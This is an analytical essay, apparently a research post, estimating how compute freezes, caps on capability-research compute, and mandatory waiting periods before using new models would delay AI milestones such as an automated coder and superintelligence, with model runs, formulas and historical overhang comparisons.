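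Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In their model, AI progress keeps accelerating without growth in compute or human labour if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is at most about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as productively with Claude as without it, after the leading Claude models had gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably an overestimate.

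If we add this feedback to the earlier calculation, with β at 1 and a 9% effect, a one-year freeze keeps about 80% of normal algorithmic gains instead of 65%, and a five-year freeze keeps about half instead of 32%. With a 15% effect, algorithms would keep improving at their full rate however long compute stayed frozen. The effect has probably been growing, so a freeze that begins later may slow algorithms less.

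Davidson and Houlden study what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. They put the probability that software progress would at first accelerate with compute held constant at about 60%. In their model, progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research labour more than doubles software quality. Their central estimate is 1.2 doublings of quality per doubling of labour, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

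Current AI agents are far from replacing human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

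*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, but explicitly excludes the possibility that experiment compute limits progress. It therefore leaves open how far algorithms can improve while compute is held down.

Algorithmic progress also depends on the type of pause. Under a compute freeze, a company can still use its new algorithms to train better models of the same size, and those models can help with research. A training halt removes much of this feedback, although the company's experiment compute keeps growing.

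## What simulations find when compute growth is frozen or capped

The ideas equation shows how fast algorithms improve when experiment compute stops growing, but when a capability arrives also depends on training compute, staff and the help researchers get from AI. The AI Futures Model simulates all of these together. In its simulation, the Automated Coder arrives nine years late if compute permanently stops growing at the start of 2027, but only one year late if growth stops at the start of 2029.

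### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding; this stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, which the project defines as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

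The same equations apply in every stage, and they form a loop:

1. **Coding labour.** Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The company divides its programmers and AI systems among the tasks, and the tasks AI can't do yet hold back the total. Adding labour in parallel has diminishing returns, so by default four times the labour does twice the work.
2. **Experiments.** Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how much experimental work the company gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, has a median of about 0.87, so extra labour can make up for only part of a shortage of compute.
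3. **Research effort.** The model multiplies experimental work by research taste. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI systems replace the researchers they outperform.
4. **Algorithms.** Research effort improves algorithms according to the ideas equation.
5. **Effective compute.** The model multiplies algorithmic efficiency by training compute. The result determines what AI can do in the next round.

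A compute freeze limits both the experiments in step 2 of this loop and the training compute in step 5. Effective compute then grows more slowly, so AI takes longer to become useful for coding and research, which slows algorithmic progress further.

Progress can still speed up under a freeze if research taste improves fast enough. Suppose each doubling of effective compute doubles research taste m times. With compute fixed, taste then grows with algorithmic efficiency A as A^m, while the difficulty of finding further improvements grows as A^β, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^(m−β). If m exceeds β, each improvement comes faster than the last, even without new chips or better coding. One developer's parameter choices give this outcome a 38% chance. In such cases a freeze can only delay very fast progress.

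The project has to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs before it can predict when one will arrive. It originally did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons and guessing which horizon would be long enough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that time horizon is too poorly defined for this, and suggests using direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also came to prefer that method. The choice of method affects the predicted delay as well as the date, because a freeze delays more distant milestones by longer.

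### Two freezes that start two years apart

One of the model's developers described the freeze runs in an online comment in early 2026. The runs use the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. In each run, the company keeps the compute it already has, but its compute for training and experiments permanently stops growing on a given date.

| | No freeze | Freeze from the start of 2027 | Freeze from the start of 2029 |
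|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | 1.33 years | well over 5 years | 4 years |
| Superintelligence | 2031 | after 2044 | about early 2035 |

The earlier freeze lengthens the wait for the Automated Coder from about three years to about 12, and the later one lengthens it from 1.2 years to 2.2. Both freezes at least triple the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so even the later freeze delays superintelligence by nearly four years.

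The developer thought the model slightly understated the effect on this last step because it leaves out AI that designs better chips. Such AI could speed up progress if there were no freeze, but would help much less if companies couldn't add compute.

These are single runs with one set of parameters, so they don't show the range of possible outcomes. The project describes many of its parameter values as intuitive guesses. The runs are more useful for showing what drives the delay than for predicting the year a capability will arrive.

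### Where the fourfold slowdown comes from

The developer also worked out the 2027 result by hand, using a simplified version of the model:

1. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year, and the project expected this to slow to twofold by 2030. Based on interviews and surveys, the model assumes that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. Compute growth therefore raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year.
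2. Human labour was growing about twofold a year, slowing to 1.5-fold. In the model, 100 times the coding labour doubles research effort. The developer raised this to a factor of three to allow for additional researchers as well as programmers. Labour growth then raises research effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 a year.
3. With values near the middle of these ranges, 1.4 and 1.15, compute supplies log(1.4) / (log(1.4) + log(1.15)), or about 70%, of the growth in research effort. Without it, effort grows at 30% of its former rate.

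Algorithmic progress doesn't fall to 30% at once. On the first day of the freeze, researchers have as much compute as they had the day before, and they miss only the compute they would have added later. If h is the normal growth rate of research effort and algorithms were improving steadily before the freeze, the ideas equation gives their rate of improvement after t years, as a fraction of normal:

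0.3 / (1 − 0.7e^(−0.3ht))

With the developer's inputs, h is about 0.48 a year. The difficulty parameter β cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Time since the freeze began | Algorithmic progress compared with normal | Average since the freeze began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% | 87% |
| 3 years | 55% | 72% |
| 5 years | 46% | 63% |
| 12 years | 34% | 49% |

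Over 12 years, then, algorithms improve at about half their normal rate. The developer's calculation implies that algorithmic progress normally accounts for about half of the growth in effective compute, and growth in training compute for the rest. With no growth in training compute and algorithms improving half as fast, overall progress falls to about a quarter of its normal rate, which matches the simulation.

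This calculation leaves out AI labour, which would soften the effect of a freeze, and the limit on what labour can do without more experiments. In the model, no amount of coding labour can raise research effort more than 15-fold. The developer guessed that the two omissions roughly cancel out for a freeze that starts in 2027.

Other estimates give labour more weight. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same growth in compute and staff, compute accounts for a little over half of the growth in research effort instead of 70%. The wait for the Automated Coder falls only from about 12 years to about 11, because the equation also makes research effort grow faster before the freeze, so researchers reach the harder ideas sooner.

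### Why the start date matters so much

A freeze stops a company from adding compute but doesn't take any away. If experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year, a company that freezes at the start of 2029 has four to nine times as much of it as one that froze at the start of 2027. The company that freezes later is also much closer to the Automated Coder, and it reaches it before most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has built up.

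These two reasons don't fully explain the one-year delay. For a milestone that was 1.2 years away, the hand calculation gives a wait of about 3.5 years, while the simulation gives 2.2 years. If training compute supplied half of all progress and its contribution stopped immediately, the wait would be at least 2.4 years even if algorithms didn't slow down.

So the company must depend less on new compute by 2029. One likely reason is that AI labour does more of the research by then and keeps improving during the freeze. Another is that compute growth was due to slow anyway, so a freeze takes away less. The company also keeps training on the chips it has, so its total training compute keeps rising for a while.

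Starting the freeze late does less to limit the delay in the step to superintelligence, because that step begins two years into the freeze, when the shortage of experiments has already slowed algorithmic progress. Coding is also fully automated by then, and further improvements in coding help less and less if the company can't run more experiments.

The starting date matters much less for the tenfold cut in *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, because the company loses the compute immediately.

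### A slowdown that nobody imposed

Compute growth could slow even if no policy restricts it. Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending in steps, waiting to see what each round earns before committing to the next.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated what such a slowdown would do to time horizons. They used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025, and assumed spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. To convert dollars into FLOP, they assumed price-performance would keep improving as it had from 2018 to 2025. On this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterward.

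Their forecast rests on a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. AI would then complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delays differ because a permanent slowdown costs more time the longer it lasts. Suppose growth falls to a fraction f of its normal rate after s years. A milestone due in year τ, after the slowdown begins, is then late by

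D = (τ − s) × (1/f − 1)

If compute growth falls to a third of its normal rate after two years, a milestone due in year 3 arrives two years late and one due in year 4 arrives four years late. Milestones due before the slowdown aren't delayed. AI reaches any given time horizon at 50% reliability before it reaches it at 80%, so a slowdown that delays both milestones delays the 80% one more, because more of the progress toward it has to be made after growth slows.

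Diminishing returns to compute make the delays longer. The curved line that fitted the Llama and Qwen results slightly better implies that each further doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues forecast with this curve, the slowdown delayed one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two, because the company needs more compute to reach the milestone and has to add most of the extra after growth has slowed. Their main figures are therefore a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

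The forecast covers one company, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. Their rule describes long-run growth, so it isn't suited to a complete freeze. Taken literally, it predicts that time horizons would stop growing, although slow progress could continue under the ideas equation behind it.

In the simplest calculation in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can increase their share of the world's AI chips, and by about 0.4 once they can't. Going from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute, which takes eight years at the average rate of 0.5. If the developers' share of chips stopped growing at the start, it would take ten years.

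That two-year delay is much shorter than the nine-year delay in the AI Futures Model's run, because chips continue to improve and algorithmic progress doesn't slow down. The calculation also leaves out AI's help with research. Including it shortens the best-guess scenario in Davidson's full simulation from eight years to five, so the delay might change too.

### A cap on compute for capability research

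Limiting companies' research could take effect sooner than freezing compute growth. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 companies use at most 15% of their compute for capability research. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

The cap covers training more capable models, running experiments on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, and running AI systems inside the company to help with any of these. It also covers research that improves both safety and capabilities. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company normally uses 64% of its compute for these activities, so the cap cuts capability research by a factor of 4.3.

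A rough check supports the size of their estimate. If a tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, then by the same equations a 4.3-fold cut slows it about threefold. An intelligence explosion due six months after the cap begins would then arrive about 12 months late. If the company normally used only 50% of its compute for capability research, the delay would be about nine months.

Gan's equation gives a shorter delay because it includes only the effect on research, not the loss of training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the same cut from 64% to 15% delays a milestone due in month 6 by 4.7 months and one due in month 18 by 9.1 months.

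The delay also has an upper limit, because the company's total compute keeps growing and the cap is a percentage of it. If total compute grows threefold a year, compute for capability research returns to its pre-cap level after 16 months, then follows its original path 16 months late. If the company's other inputs grow as they would have without the cap, no milestone can be delayed by more than 16 months. Fourfold growth lowers the limit to 13 months.

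The delay from a permanent freeze has no such limit. The company falls further behind each year, so the delay is longer for more distant milestones. To get a similar effect, a government would have to lower the percentage every year or fix the amount of research compute instead of its share.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a compute cap with a rule that lets companies use only older or weaker models for AI research. The cap slows progress immediately, while the rule on models has more effect in the long run.

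### Freezes that end

The nine-year delay depends on the freeze being permanent. We can extend the developer's hand calculation to a freeze that ends, for an Automated Coder due three years after the freeze begins:

| Length of the freeze | Delay if compute returns to trend at once | Delay if growth resumes from the frozen level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 9 days | 9 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 2.3 years |
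| Permanent | 9.4 years | 9.4 years |

If compute growth only returns to its old rate, the company recovers about a quarter of the time lost to the freeze. Training compute stays behind by the full length of the freeze. Algorithms fall behind by less, because hiring continues and researchers keep working with the compute they have.

If compute returns to trend immediately, the company only has to make up the missed research, and its extra chips let it do so quickly.

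An immediate return is much harder after a long freeze. After three years, the company would have to increase its compute 8- to 27-fold overnight. It could do so if it had kept buying chips to serve customers during the freeze, but not if the freeze had also stopped it from building data centers. *GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand compute quickly than gradually. With costs like these, the recovery would take longer and the delay would fall between the two columns.

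The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to train a better model on the new compute, so the nine days in the table are best read as a sign that little research was lost rather than as a forecast.

The opposite kind of pause stops software progress and lets compute grow. Plan A, the agreement set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is an example. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if the agreement broke down early. It assumes that software progress stops around 2030, while compute grows 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, the explosion would run 25 times as fast after a breakdown in 2033 and about 600 times as fast after one in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise last a year would then last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in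 2040.

Forethought is concerned with how little time this leaves to respond, but the delay can be calculated from the same figures. An explosion that would have run from 2030 to 2031 ends in early 2033, two years late, so catch-up offsets about a third of the three-year pause. If the agreement lasts until 2040, the explosion ends nine years late, and catch-up offsets only a tenth of the pause.

### The results side by side

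The first eight rows describe restrictions or slowdowns with no fixed end, and the last three describe temporary pauses. The figures for the share of chips and for the temporary pauses are calculated from the models' inputs rather than taken from published simulations.

| What changes | Start | Duration | Milestone, with its original date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiment compute stop growing | 2027 | Permanent | Automated Coder (2030) | 9 years |
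| Training and experiment compute stop growing | 2027 | Permanent | Superintelligence (2031) | over 12 years |
| Training and experiment compute stop growing | 2029 | Permanent | Automated Coder (2030) | 1 year |
| Training and experiment compute stop growing | 2029 | Permanent | Superintelligence (2031) | nearly 4 years |
| OpenAI's compute grows more slowly | About 2028 | Permanent | One-month tasks at 50% reliability (2029) | 4 years |
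| OpenAI's compute grows more slowly | About 2028 | Permanent | One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| Developers' share of the world's AI chips stops growing | When AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks | Permanent | AI that can do all cognitive tasks (8 years later) | 2 years |
| Capability research limited to 15% of compute | January 2027 | No fixed end | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |
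| Compute stops growing, then resumes from the frozen level | 2027 | 3 years | Automated Coder (2030) | 2.3 years |
| Compute stops growing, then returns to trend | 2027 | 3 years | Automated Coder (2030) | 4 months |
| Software progress stops while compute grows | 2030 | 3 years | End of a one-year intelligence explosion (2031) | 2 years |

The 15% cap appears to cause much less delay than the 2027 freeze, even though the cap takes away three quarters of a company's research compute and the freeze takes away none. Part of the difference comes from the cap's built-in limit, and the rest comes from the forecasts behind the two figures. In the freeze run, the Automated Coder is three years away at the start of 2027, while Larsen and Dean wrote in November 2026, after the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates much earlier.

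### How newer forecasts change the delays

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had also concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Whitfill and colleagues had used a doubling time of seven months. Six doublings take three and a half years at seven months each but only two years at four months each, so AI could reach some of the milestones in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

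The larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They concluded that the model had been wrong, but couldn't establish why.

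On the new forecast, a freeze at the start of 2027 would resemble the old run in which the freeze began in 2029, because the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would be close and AI would already be doing much of the research. One of the forecasters' simple extrapolations puts the milestone in July 2027. If a January freeze multiplied the remaining time by about 1.8, as in the 2029 run, the milestone would arrive five months late.

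How far to trust that factor depends on what caused the recent acceleration. If AI labour caused most of it, as METR estimates, progress relies less on new compute than the old runs assumed, and a freeze would cause a shorter delay. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half. In this account, when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and this extra compute explains much of the speedup. A freeze would stop that growth in experiments, so the delay would be longer than five months.

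## Why repeated waiting periods can delay progress by more than the wait

A company can slow its research without giving up any compute if its researchers stop using its newest AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes a full pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed a law that would use this method to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

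Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period for its own models as an experiment. During a wait, its researchers can keep working with the previous model.

### How the delay adds up

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it, and each takes 180 days of work at the speed the company has at the start. With a 60-day wait, progress goes as follows:

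1. The company finishes model 1 on day 180, the same day as without the rule.
2. For the next 60 days, researchers keep using their old model. They complete 60 of the 180 days of work that model 2 requires.
3. On day 240, they switch to model 1 and do the remaining work in 80 days. Model 2 is ready on day 320 instead of day 300.

The 60-day wait delays progress by only 20 days, because research continues during the wait at two thirds of the speed it could have had. But the company loses time again with the next model.

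| Model | Ready without waits | Ready with 60-day waits | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 180 | Day 180 | none |
| 2 | Day 300 | Day 320 | 20 days |
| 3 | Day 380 | Day 420 | 40 days |
| 4 | Day 433 | Day 493 | 60 days |
| 5 | Day 469 | Day 547 | 78 days |
| 6 | Day 493 | Day 584 | 92 days |

If we count one wait as the length of the pause, the recovered fraction for model 6 is 1 − 92/60, or −0.53. By then, the company finishes each model before the previous one's wait ends, so its researchers never work with the newest model.

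As long as each model takes longer to develop than the wait lasts, a wait of w days costs w × (1 − 1/r) days, where r is the speedup from one model to the next. If models improve in many small steps and the wait applies to each step, the total delay is at most

D = w × ln S

Here S is the factor by which better AI speeds up research between the start of the rule and the milestone. The delay can therefore exceed the wait only if S is above about 2.7. The delay is below this maximum if the company's compute is growing, because the company then makes up the lost work with more chips.

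### What the simulations give

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the waiting-period proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the simulation, research continues during a wait with the best model already deployed, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

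Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones:

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 weeks | 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

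The delay grows with the distance to the milestone, as in the example. For superintelligence, the recovered fraction is −1.6 with a 14-day wait and −1.1 with a 60-day wait. Each day of the longer wait adds less delay because the longer wait slows progress more, and a 60-day-old model is less out of date when progress is slower.

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If a company could use smaller improvements immediately, its researchers would fall less far behind and the delay would be shorter. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation of the result.

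Häggström (2026) makes a simpler estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, and no progress happens during the waits, a 14-day wait per generation adds up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that, mainly because they assume that researchers keep working during the waits.

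Even 126 days is short compared with the time Amodei hopes to gain. Gould and Bostock point out that his first essay on pacing discussed the benefits of an extra year or two.

### One 60-day halt or many 60-day waits

Gan also considers a rule that restricts which models a company can use for research. If the company has to use the model it had ℓ months earlier, the equation for progress becomes

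dF/dt = φ(F(t − ℓ)) × (xK)^ε

Only the first factor has changed. Research still uses all of its usual compute, but its productivity depends on an older model.

The lag therefore slows research more when capability has risen more during the past ℓ months. At full speed in Gan's scenario, capability rises by 3% of the scale in the first 60 days and by 40% in the last 60. Switching from the newest model to a 60-day-old one would slow research by 6% after the first 60 days, but by 60% at the end.

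We can use the same equation to compare a repeated wait with a single halt to all research. In the table, we assume that the company keeps its starting model until the first improvement's waiting period ends, and that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Milestone due | Delay from one 60-day research halt | Delay from a 60-day wait for every new model |
|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | 60 days | almost none |
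| Month 6 | 43 days | 9 days |
| Month 12 | 31 days | 26 days |
| Month 15 | 26 days | 42 days |
| Month 18 | 22 days | 78 days |

The company recovers from the halt as its compute grows, but the waits delay it more and more as AI improves faster. Nearly half of the 78-day delay builds up over the last three months of progress. By the last milestone, even repeated 14-day waits cause a delay of about 23 days, slightly more than the single 60-day halt does.

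These delays are shorter than Gould and Bostock's partly because Gan's scenario ends before superintelligence and because better AI speeds up research only tenfold in it.

A one-time delay to a training run slows progress far less than a halt to research. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic is adopting the 14-day wait and also postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Lifland's modeling gives a median delay of two to three days for dangerous capabilities, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept it in place throughout the takeoff.

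### What the wait blocks and when it starts

A wait would delay progress much more if it also stopped the company from developing the next model. In the example with six models, each 60-day wait would then add the full 60 days to the delay instead of 20.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, considers this stricter version and rejects it, partly because better algorithms would accumulate while training stood still. The post instead proposes a wait for each checkpoint, a saved version of a model from during or after training. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint, then use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Meanwhile, it could continue to train the same model.

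If the wait for an early checkpoint starts during training, researchers can begin using that checkpoint before the final model has completed its own wait. They lose little research speed if the checkpoint is nearly as good as the final model. A wait that began only after the company finished training would hold them back for longer.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests starting the waiting period later, at a model's public release. A company would have to make each model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. If preparing the release took a month after training, the company's researchers would wait about four months to use the model for that work.

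### Waits compared with caps on compute

elifland and romeo compare caps on research compute with two restrictions on models. A lag requires a company to use models of at least a certain age for AI research, or models no more capable than those it had at that time. A freeze sets a level of capability above which it can't use models for AI research at all. They judge caps to be about as good as lags and freezes or slightly better, but think the difference is small enough that political feasibility could decide between them.

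Gan's equation shows how the timing of the delay differs. The cap in this table cuts capability research from half of the company's compute to 7.7%. The lag is the nine months suggested by the AI Futures Project, and the freeze is at the level of the Automated Coder, where the scenario begins.

| Milestone due | Delay from the cap | Delay from a nine-month lag | Delay from a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
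| Month 6 | 6.5 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| Month 12 | 9.9 months | 2.5 months | 3.0 months |
| Month 18 | 12 months | 7.3 months | 12.1 months |

The last milestone arrives about a year late under either the cap or the freeze, but the cap causes more than half of its delay in the first six months of progress. The lag and the freeze have little effect until AI has improved well beyond the models researchers can use. If the lag also forced the company to give up models it was already using, it would slow research from the first day.

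The nine-month lag delays the last milestone by less than nine months, so the recovered fraction is positive here. With a lag this long, progress accelerates much less, and the company adds a lot of compute before it reaches the milestone. Even an endless lag could not delay the milestone by more than the 12.1 months of the freeze.

A government might not need separate systems to enforce the two kinds of rule. It could verify lags with the same audited records of compute use that Larsen and Dean propose for their 15% cap.

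### If AI contributes less to research

If AI didn't help with research, waiting to use a new model wouldn't delay progress. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research now and how much it will in the future.

Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI, based on METR's guess that AI caused roughly 80% of Anthropic's twofold acceleration. METR also considered an overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold plausible. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half. If so, AI contributed less than a 1.4-fold speedup to the twofold acceleration, because the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale and the square root of two is about 1.4.

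The formula D = w × ln S gives the longest delay that a wait could cause while AI's contribution grew by a given factor:

| Speedup from better AI (S) | Maximum delay, 14-day wait | Maximum delay, 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 5 days | 20 days |
| 1.7× | 7 days | 32 days |
| 3× | 15 days | 66 days |
| 10× | 32 days | 138 days |

If a 60-day wait had been in force while AI's contribution grew to its present size, it would have delayed progress by about a month at most. A 14-day wait would produce Gould and Bostock's 37-day delay only if better AI sped up research at least 14-fold more by the time of superintelligence. Current evidence shows that AI already helps with research, but not that its contribution will grow that much.

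Tadepalli's explanation is also a reason to prefer caps to waits, because a cap would directly restrict compute for experiments, while the company could keep adding that compute during a wait.

AI may also improve at some parts of research more slowly than at others. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of judgment: predicting which results from small experiments will hold up in larger ones, and recognizing whether a better test score reflects something useful in the real world. AI can practice the first with quick feedback, but the second is harder to measure. If AI improves at the second one sixth as fast as at the first, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027 in the adapted model.

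On this slower path, a 60-day-old model would be less out of date, so the rule would slow research less each day. But the rule would also apply for much longer. The maximum delay depends on the total speedup from AI by the milestone, so a slower takeoff reduces that delay only if AI ends up contributing less to research.

There is another reason to doubt the estimates for later milestones. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that progress beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher may depend on work outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. Waiting to use new models for AI research would add little delay to that work. If this bottleneck is important, Lifland's two-month estimate for the Superhuman AI Researcher is more reliable than the longer delays estimated for later milestones.

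## Evidence on whether progress catches up after an interruption

After a halt, developers can make up lost time only if they can skip the models they would have trained in the meantime or train them much faster than usual. The constant-growth formula assumes they can skip these models, and Gan's equation assumes they can train them faster.

### Whether developers can skip steps

In the AI Impacts post on overhang, Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4, released in 2023, would have been if someone had done an equally large training run in 2018. The 2018 model would have been weaker because methods were older and because nobody had experience with runs of nearly that size. Only the inexperience matters for a training halt, because researchers keep improving their methods while training is stopped.

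Nobody did such a run, and current estimates of algorithmic progress are too rough to predict how it would have performed. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, the 2018 run would have been about as good as a 2023 run with 1/500 of the compute. If they improved tenfold a year, the figure is 1/100,000. These figures differ by a factor of nearly 200, so a tenfold loss from inexperience could easily go undetected.

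Stein-Perlman doesn't know how much a recent training run helps developers do one ten times larger. At one extreme he describes, developers can turn money into compute and compute into capability at any scale. At the other, they waste almost everything they spend on runs far larger than any before.

We can add this uncertainty to the constant-growth formula with one more parameter, u, the share of the accumulated gains that developers can use when training resumes. If they never recover the rest, distant milestones arrive (1 − uw)δ late instead of (1 − w)δ. For a 12-month halt at current growth rates, the delays are:

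| Share of accumulated gains that developers can use (u) | Spending resumes from its old level | Spending returns to trend at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8 months | none |
| 75% | 5.8 months | 3.0 months |
| 50% | 7.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 0% | 12 months | 12 months |

Lowering u from 100% to 50% changes the delay by about as much as going from one end to the other of the range of estimates for how fast algorithms improve. Across that range, the delay from a spending freeze varied from 2.6 to 7.1 months.

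Skipping steps is probably easier after a short halt. Training compute normally grows fivefold in a year, so a developer returning to trend after a 12-month halt has to make a fivefold jump, which is smaller than the tenfold step in Stein-Perlman's example. After a three-year halt, the jump is 125-fold. Suppose each run takes four months and can be at most ten times as large as the last. The developer could then return to trend in one run after a 12-month halt, with no added delay, but would need three runs after a three-year halt, which would add eight months to the delay.

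### Overhang in other technologies

Stein-Perlman doubted that good historical comparisons exist. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for them that covered 135 entries in a database of costs and production volumes and 21 case studies of sudden technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. The target pattern was steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. A case counted as overhang only if something outside the technology caused the pause and better inputs drove the recovery. The search also included technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

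The post's one-word answer to whether progress catches up after an interruption is "No". The closest match to catch-up was the land speed record, which did not change from 1939 to 1947 and rose little until 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed.

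According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year at about the time of the first jet car. The record still did not quite return to its prewar trend, and it soon stalled again. The amount of time recovered depends on how one draws the trend. The early jet cars brought jumps worth 12 and 13 years of progress when measured against several separate lines, but no jump was worth more than ten years when measured against a single straight line through all the records.

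Other cases fit less well. The capacity of optical cables paused and then returned to trend, but the pause had a technical cause. The next design needed three changes at once, whereas most earlier ones had needed only one. For alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933, AI Impacts found no usable data on production costs. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

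A reader of the post proposed the US Navy between the world wars as an example. Arms treaties limited warship building until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By 1945 the navy had about eight times as many aircraft carriers as at the start of the war, counting a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. The post's author looked at tonnage data and saw apparent overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. He then discarded the data because it mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. A naval history blogger added that the United States would have built a large fleet in any war with Japan, with or without the treaties. The example is therefore better evidence about how budgets change than about whether progress can skip steps. If a pause ends because rivals feel threatened, spending could rise above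 its old trend instead of just returning to it.

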